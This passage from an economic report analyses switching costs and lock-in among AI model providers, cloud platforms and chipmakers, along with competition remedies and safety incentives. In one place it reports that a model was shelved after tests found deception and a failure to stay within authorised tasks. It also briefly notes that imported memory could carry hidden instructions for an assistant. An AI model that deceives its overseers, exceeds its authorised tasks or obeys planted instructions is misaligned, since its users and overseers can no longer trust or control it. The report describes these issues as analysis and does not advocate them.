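| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four firms' share barely moved for a year and then fell by almost two thirds in six months, even though use of their models nearly tripled.

Token shares overstate how much business the four firms lost, because many of the models that gained share were cheaper. In data from mid-2025 that Taboga cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If the four firms still charged $1.86 on average in July 2026 and everyone else charged $0.23, the four would have received about 70% of the money for 23% of the tokens.

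In the same 2025 data, customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models, although open models performed about 90% as well. Taboga attributes customers' willingness to pay more for closed models to reliability, integration and a wish to avoid switching costs. A large enough saving can outweigh these reasons. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

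Share prices give some idea of which firms investors expected a new model to hurt. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model with unusually low reported costs. Chip companies' shares fell most, with Nvidia down 17.0%. In July 2026, another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 at prices much closer to those of the leading models. The largest falls were in the shares of two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0% and 1.8%.

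Taboga's explanation is that the leading US firms have distribution, integrated products and customers' trust, while a developer with little besides its model is vulnerable. The pattern is consistent with this, but it doesn't separate the effect of switching costs from the effects of those other advantages. Both periods coincided with company earnings reports, and the second also with renewed conflict between the US and Iran. Futures on private companies may also be thinly traded. A rival's capacity matters too. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded what it could serve.

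### What a business would leave behind

A business that changes models keeps most of its own data but may have to redo much of the work built around the old model.

| Asset | What happens in a move |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The text moves, but the new model may respond differently |
| Tests | The questions move, but the business may need to adjust how it scores answers |
| Fine-tuned model (given extra training on the customer's examples) | The examples move, but the training starts again |
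| Agent set-up | Staff reconnect tools and reset passwords and permissions |
| Stored memory and project instructions | Some can be exported, often incompletely |

The Autorité de la concurrence adds staff training, a temporary loss of productivity, security approvals and contracts lasting several years.

A comparison of Kimi K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how to weigh these costs against the saving. Kimi K3's token price was roughly half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tended to use a lot of tokens, so Taboga also compares the cost of running the same set of tests, which was 29% lower with Kimi K3. At that rate, a company spending $1 million a year on GPT-5.6 Sol would save about $290,000 a year by switching, but would get answers at about half the speed. If it expected to change models again after six months, it would save only $145,000, so a move costing $200,000 would lose money. Rapid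 progress gives customers more chances to switch but less time to recover the cost of each move. As with chips, only the extra work caused by switching should be counted, since customers who stay also have to retest when their supplier replaces a model.

Customers do not always upgrade, even within one family of models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers were still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models appeared. The work of integrating a new version may be one reason, but some customers may have found the old model good enough, and the data come from a single snapshot.

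Other businesses make sure in advance that they can switch models. The French authority cites the utility company Veolia, which reportedly uses almost every model on Amazon's marketplace. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most capable models for several weeks, which gave customers outside the US another reason to keep a second supplier.

### When more openness can backfire

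A provider can influence how much of a customer's work carries over to a rival. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this over two periods. In the first, a provider sets its fee and decides how much to publish about its model, including tools for adapting it. A business then builds a product on the model and, through experience, learns to adapt that family of models more easily. In the second period, a rival model arrives. Publishing more makes the provider's own model easier to adapt at first, but also makes the rival's model easier to adapt later.

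Suppose, using invented numbers, that full publication by the provider would save the business $70,000 when it adapts the rival's model. If the provider charges a high fee, the business uses its model sparingly and gains experience worth $40,000, but only if it stays. To keep the customer, the provider must then publish little enough that moving to the rival saves less than $40,000. If it charges a low fee, the business uses the model more and gains experience worth $60,000, so the provider can publish more without losing the customer. Where experience is worth very little, the provider does best to publish everything, charge a high fee and let the customer go.

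Suppose a law requires full publication. The $70,000 saving exceeds even the $60,000 value of the business's experience, so the business will leave whatever fee it paid at the start. With no reason left to keep the fee low, the provider raises it. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the harm from the higher fee outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the business can reuse its experience with the rival's model, because the provider then has a harder time keeping the customer in the first place. A subsidy for using AI can also backfire, since the provider may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

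The model has one business customer and one future rival, but real customers can already choose among several providers. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how a disclosure rule could go wrong than for estimating how often one would.

### Why defaults and memory matter more to consumers

Consumers have less to rebuild than businesses when they switch providers, and free versions let them try a second assistant. The Autorité de la concurrence found that both groups often use several. But consumers tend to use assistants already built into their devices and apps. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. A default gives its owner an advantage even without a network effect, but not a decisive one, since OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without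 owning a phone operating system or an office suite.

A consumer who leaves an assistant loses past conversations and the instructions stored in projects. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that reduces this loss. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, which summarizes the information it has stored about the user, and then copies the summary into Claude. Google offered a similar tool in France from May. The French authority points out that the old provider could instruct its assistant to refuse such requests. The tools also work better for switching completely than for using two assistants side by side, because they don't keep the two memories in sync. Memory would matter more if people came to rely on one assistant for everything.

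For now, many consumers are willing to try a rival. Claude passed ChatGPT in the App Store during a boycott over OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). App Store rankings mostly reflect new downloads, so they are weak evidence of how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) examined mobile-app data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that major launches tended to expand the whole category, with little sign that one assistant gained at another's expense.

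### Why three large providers are not a tipped market

The French authority reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, a figure from the research firm Sensor Tower. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) breaks this down as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude.

ChatGPT, the market leader, has lost share, whereas it would be gaining share if the market were tipping toward one provider. The American Bazaar reports that its share stood at 50% until January 2026. The leader in model quality also changes often. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that Google had taken first place on its index. Three weeks later, models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked ahead of Google's newest release.

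ChatGPT's share can fall without people leaving it, however. The American Bazaar gives monthly users as more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower adds up each assistant's users and counts a person who uses two assistants twice. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%, even though all 100 still use it. The figures are therefore good evidence against tipping but poor evidence that switching is easy.

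Three firms can dominate a market because training is expensive, computing power is scarce and they have ways to reach users, even if the market isn't moving towards any one of them. Such a market can still serve customers badly, for instance if the three stop competing hard on price. It could also begin to tip towards one firm if people settled on one assistant, if the best plug-ins worked with only one provider, or if agents dealt only with agents from the same firm.

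The six recommendations in the French opinion, which is advisory, mostly concern access and switching:

- Governments should apply existing law fully and try guidelines before new rules, and any new rules should come from the EU.
- Competition authorities should watch large technology firms' investments in rival agent developers, users' freedom to replace default assistants, and the way agents rank the services they recommend.
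- Authorities should also protect fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute models.
- Public bodies should help users compare products.
- Providers should let users move without a significant loss of information or functions, and large firms should let outside agents work with their other services.
- The standards for shopping through agents should be open, with no dominant firm in control.

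These recommendations suit a market with weak network effects and growing switching costs. The recommendation on standards is most directly aimed at preventing a future network effect from favouring one firm.

### How lock-in affects safety

In *Economics*, Anderson argues that a firm racing to establish a platform acts rationally when it ships an insecure product first. It needs customers and outside developers quickly, and security work slows both the firm and the developers. Once the firm has won, it adds security, but often in a way that strengthens lock-in by controlling which products work with its own.

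Some measures by AI providers could serve both purposes. Many providers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy, and some forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. But if a provider that launches a month late can still win customers, the pressure to launch early should be weaker in AI than in Anderson's platform race.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how switching costs affect a provider's efforts to reduce harm after the sale. The provider decides how much to spend on those efforts, knowing that it will pay a penalty only if harm occurs and someone has evidence of it. Some of that evidence comes from the customer's own monitoring, which is worth the effort only if the customer can act on what it finds, by leaving or obtaining compensation. A higher switching cost makes it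 harder for the customer to act, so the customer monitors less and the provider faces less risk of a penalty. The provider then does less to prevent harm, though it may still supply all the documents that buyers require.

In the model, a switching cost of *s* divides the customer's power to act by 1 + *s*. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the probability of harm is 60% if the provider does nothing.

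| Switching cost | Independent audits | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Too high to leave | None | 42% |
| 9 | None | 37% |
| 1 | None | 27% |
| 0 | None | 21% |
| 1 | Strong | 0% |

The rows for a customer who cannot leave and for a switching cost of zero were calculated for this report from the same equations. The inputs are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. Removing switching costs halves the harm, and the rest remains because the provider still controls much of the evidence. Audits as strong as those in the last row would bring the harm to zero even for a customer who could not leave.

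OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, is hard to reconcile with either argument. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

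A firm that put speed above everything would have released the model. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a provider limits harm only to avoid penalties, and OpenAI may have feared regulators or lawsuits. But it may also have expected customers to notice the faults and move to rivals they already used, or it may have valued its standards for their own sake. Burnat and Davidson's model includes neither motive. Customers are also more likely to notice an agent that exceeds its instructions than a hidden security flaw, so Anderson's argument may still hold for harms that buyers can't see. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

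One decision isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test would compare how quickly providers fix the same fault for customers who can easily leave and for those who can't.

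## Choosing a competition remedy

A remedy for lock-in has to address what keeps customers from switching. Free data transfers don't help a customer whose software runs on only one provider's database, and fining Nvidia would not make it easier to rewrite CUDA code for other chips.

| What protects the supplier | Remedy | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit charges | Cap or ban them | EU Data Act | Rewriting software costs far more than the charge |
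| Incompatible products | Duty to share interfaces, or a right to reverse-engineer | EU decision against Microsoft, 2004 | The owner delays or keeps changing the product |
| Stored data and memory | Right to a usable copy | Portable phone numbers | The copy is incomplete or soon out of date |
| A dominant firm's terms for rivals | Special rules for that firm | EU and UK digital markets laws | The rules come late or fit the market badly |
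| Ownership of products that rivals need | Block the purchase or attach conditions | US merger review | The firm licenses the assets instead |
| Pressure on buyers | Investigate, fine and order a stop | French and US inquiries into Nvidia | The case takes years and leaves switching costs in place |

### Exit charges

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. Until 12 January 2027, a cloud provider may charge a departing customer no more than the provider's own cost of the switch. From that date, it may not charge for switching at all, including for moving the data. The Act also limits the notice period to two months and normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.

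For the customer in the earlier example, who faced an $80,000 egress bill and $1 million of rewriting, the ban reduces the cost of leaving by only 7%. A weaker rule covers customers who use two clouds side by side, capping transfer charges at the provider's cost. If the cap lowered the charge from 8 cents a gigabyte to 1 cent (both invented figures), the customer who moves 200,000 gigabytes a month would pay $24,000 a year instead of $192,000. The cap could therefore be worth more to that customer than the ban.

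Early-termination penalties do not count as switching charges under the Act, so a customer who committed to a minimum spend may still owe the unspent remainder after leaving early. Providers can also raise other prices to make up for the lost switching fees.

### Incompatible products

An authority can order a firm to give rivals the information they need to make their products work with its own. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to do this for rivals' server software that had to work with Windows, and fined it €497 million. In 2008 it fined Microsoft another €899 million for charging rivals too much for the information until October 2007. A court later reduced the second fine to €860 million. A duty to share therefore achieves little unless the authority also sets a deadline, limits the price and has someone competent check the documentation.

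The Data Act imposes a milder duty on providers of databases and other cloud software, which must offer open interfaces and export customers' data in a common format. But the new provider's database may work differently, so customers would still have to do much of the rewriting.

The alternative is to let rivals work out the details for themselves. This suits CUDA, where the main legal obstacle to a translation layer is Nvidia's licence. Since 1991, EU law has allowed a lawful user to decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) when this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it, and a contract cannot remove that right. Part of Nvidia's restriction may therefore be unenforceable in the EU, although it's uncertain how a court would apply the exception to the output of Nvidia's tools. US courts have treated similar copying as fair use, but have also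 enforced contracts in which users gave up the right to do it.

Voiding such clauses would require no engineering work from Nvidia and would help buyers who lack the source code of their CUDA software. It would not make the translated code fast, though, and in the earlier example the saving disappeared when that code's speed fell from 85% to 80% of the original.

### Data and memory

Until May 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies lost its toll-free number. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that as the numbers became portable, AT&T reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free service. A portability rule can benefit even customers who stay with their supplier, because the supplier has to take into account that they might leave.

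Unlike a phone number, which works the same way on any network, an assistant's memory may not work the same way with another provider, since it includes the assistant's own conclusions about the user. EU privacy law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they provided. Regulators read this to include records of a person's activity but not inferences the company drew from those records, so a user could probably demand past conversations but not the assistant's summary of them.

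To help people who use two assistants, a portability rule would have to require continuous access to their data instead of a single copy. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires this, but only for services the European Commission has designated.

### Dominant cloud firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on gatekeepers, large firms with services that businesses depend on to reach customers. In November 2025, the European Commission opened inquiries into Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Microsoft's, Azure. Neither meets the law's usual thresholds for size and user numbers, but the Commission can still designate a service on other evidence. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), a June press release, cites lock-in, high switching costs and investment that seems to have far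 outpaced that of competitors.

The Commission's preliminary view is also that the two firms' AI tools and partnerships are a decisive factor in how customers choose a cloud. The CMA found in 2025 that AI played only a limited role, but demand may have changed in the year between the two findings. If the Commission is right, lower egress fees will achieve less, because customers may choose a cloud for the AI models it offers.

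Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission planned to designate AWS and Azure that month. The Commission made no decision in November. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026) wrote in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed Reuters sources expected the designation but that the Commission had not confirmed it.

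Once designated, the firms would have six months to comply. They could not favour their own products, and they would have to make their services work with rivals' services and let customers move their data. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeat offences. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA (InternetUA, *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon*, 2026), both far below that limit.

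These duties may not suit cloud computing. Foo noted for Reuters that regulators have so far applied the DMA to services such as search, social media and app stores. A third inquiry is examining whether the duties work for cloud services. IBTimes reported in *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power* (2025) that the inquiry had an 18-month deadline, which means about May 2027, and expected it to propose changes. If the Commission designates AWS and Azure in December, they will have to comply by June, weeks after the inquiry is due to report.

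AWS objects that the Data Act already regulates cloud services. But that law mainly makes it easier to leave or combine providers and does little about how a provider treats rival products on its own platform. Microsoft complains that the inquiries left out Google. Google's share of cloud infrastructure was only 5 to 10% in the CMA's figures, but Microsoft's complaint is stronger if customers now choose a cloud for its AI, since Google has some of the best models.

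### The UK's voluntary route

In July 2025, the CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS strategic market status, a designation that lets it write rules for a single firm. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose not to prioritise this for cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that the CMA pointed to changes the two firms had made to egress fees and interoperability. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* also cites the government's emphasis on growth and how fast the technology was changing as influences.

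Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* points out that the commitments are not binding. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic because firms' cooperation helps limit a remedy's unintended consequences. This approach was also quick, with the changes coming eight months after the final report.

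In its update of 16 October, listed in *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft could still do more to improve choice. In November it began asking cloud developers about identity and access management, which controls who may use which systems, and Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines. Moving either can take engineers a lot of work, so the CMA seems to be turning from fees to a larger part of the switching cost.

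The CMA dealt separately with Microsoft's licensing terms, which make its software more expensive or harder to use on rival clouds. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and proposed giving the company strategic market status on 16 October. A final decision is expected by February 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. Designation alone would not change the licensing terms, because the CMA would have to impose specific requirements through a separate process. Still, changing the terms may be the most promising of the cloud remedies, because Microsoft could do it without redesigning any product and new customers would benefit as well as existing ones.

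### Nvidia's acquisitions

Merger review can stop a firm from gaining control of something its rivals need. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models and data. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and a way to harm rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

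The concern is an indirect network effect. If Hugging Face released tools for Nvidia chips first, or gave more prominence to models tuned for those chips, AMD's customers would wait longer for software that worked well. The department could try to block the purchase or seek a promise of equal treatment for rival chips. Such a promise would preserve any benefits of the deal, but someone would have to monitor it for years, and small differences in engineering effort are hard to detect.

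Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, shows how a firm might avoid merger review. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and is examining whether it chose this structure to escape review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, considers the case hard to prove, because merger law generally depends on who controls a company and Groq still exists.

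A rival can keep its name and patents in a deal like Nvidia's and still lose the people who made it a threat. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system promoting innovation. The department is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal, though it could seek fines if it found wrongdoing. An authority that wants to prevent such deals therefore needs to know about them beforehand, which would mean extending the duty to report mergers to cover large licences combined with hiring.

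### Nvidia's conduct

The Justice Department also has a broader investigation into Nvidia, which began under President Biden. Officials are examining the company's agreements, investments and sales methods, and whether it pressured customers. In France, investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and the competition authority warned in 2024 that the AI industry depended on CUDA. Stanciuc (2026), in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reports that the authority's head of investigations said in July that the inquiry was almost over but gave no date for a ruling. Both cases were still open in late October.

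An order barring Nvidia from pressuring buyers would help AMD compete for customers who can switch, but it would not help a small buyer that would have to rewrite 500 CUDA kernels first. CUDA's popularity is not illegal in itself, so a ruling against Nvidia over CUDA would need evidence that the company had abused its position, perhaps through its licence terms.

France's Autorité de la concurrence co-hosted a G7 competition summit on inputs for AI in Paris on 4 December 2026 (announced in *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such meetings help authorities share evidence and coordinate, but only an individual authority or court can impose a remedy on Nvidia.

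### Objections to forcing markets open

**Suppliers use the profits they expect from lock-in to fund low initial prices and early investment.** In the earlier two-period example, the customer paid 70 at first and just under 130 later. If a rule removed the switching cost before the first sale, the price would be 100 in both periods and the total would not change. If the rule came as a surprise after the first sale, the customer would pay 70 and then 100, and the supplier would lose 30. Suppliers who feared another surprise would then stop offering discounts. That is a good reason to announce rules early, as the EU did by phasing out switching charges over three years.

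Farrell and Klemperer think that incompatibility more often softens competition than sharpens it, which weakens the case for having no rules. AWS warns that duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act could deter investment in Europe, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Customers invest too, and they may be reluctant to build on a platform they cannot leave. For example, IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Intel licensed AMD to make its chips.

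**Forced compatibility can freeze a design or create security holes.** If a law fixes how two products connect, engineers may need a regulator's permission to improve the connection. This risk is greatest for AI chips, whose designs change every 12 to 18 months. A regulator can reduce it by requiring firms to publish their interfaces and give notice of changes, without prescribing how the interfaces are designed.

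Portability and interoperability requirements can create security risks. A thief who breaks into an account could use a portability tool to take years of conversations at once, and an imported memory could contain hidden instructions for the new assistant. Firms can also use security as an excuse. In 2024, Apple withheld from EU users a feature that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, saying that the interoperability rules in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) could force it to compromise security. Outsiders had trouble judging how true this was. The DMA allows gatekeepers to take protective measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and the firm must justify them.

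**A remedy may arrive after the market has moved.** The CMA began its cloud inquiry in October 2023. If UK cloud spending has kept growing by nearly 30% a year, it will be about 2.4 times its October 2023 level by February 2027, when the decision on Microsoft is due. Over roughly the same period, several of the largest AI companies placed big orders for AMD chips while the French case continued.

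The delay matters less where customers rarely switch. When fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year, a remedy that takes three years still reaches almost all of them. The delay matters more for AI models, where shares on OpenRouter shifted sharply within six months. For chips, AI systems that write kernels may reduce porting costs before an authority can, so a long case about CUDA could protect buyers who no longer need protection.

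### Does more competition make AI safer?

More competition could make AI less safe by adding developers to a race, or safer by making it less damaging to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models both effects. In the model, several developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each knows its own skill but not its rivals', and can go faster by taking less care. How much care the winner takes determines the probability of disaster.

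Suppose that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that abandoning all care adds 1 to a developer's speed. With *n* developers, the probability of disaster is then

1 − *n* ÷ [(*n* + 1) × (1 + *e*(*n* − 1))]

Here *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a careful rival, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

| Developers | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.75 | *e* = 0.5 |
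|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 83% | 79% | 72% |

Suppose a remedy increases the number of developers from three to five and reduces *e* from its starting value of 1. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 75% to 72%. If *e* falls only to 0.75, the risk rises to 79%. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but they are useful for comparing remedies.

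Portable memory would probably make losing less harmful, mainly because a developer that launches late could still win customers back. Cheaper access to chips would probably mainly add developers. Neither would reduce *e* much if the first powerful system gave its owner a lasting advantage unrelated to customers, which is the situation Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

Competition has also had mixed effects in other industries. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied English hospitals after a reform that let patients choose between them at prices fixed by the government. Death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) studied garages that test vehicle emissions in New York State. Garages with more local competitors were more lenient, because drivers wanted to pass the test and the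 pollution harmed other people.

Patients wanted safer care but drivers wanted a lenient test, and AI customers could resemble either, depending on the harm. A business will want to leave a provider whose agent deletes its files, so lower switching costs should encourage providers to prevent that. It has much less reason to leave a provider whose model helps someone else design a weapon, and a customer who wants such help may prefer the least careful provider. To prevent harms like these, safety rules have to apply to every developer, however many there are. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, also recommend safety standards, but their concern is too little competition. They expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, so they recommend keeping it open to entrants and setting safety standards as well, because competition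 alone may be too weak to discipline the leader.
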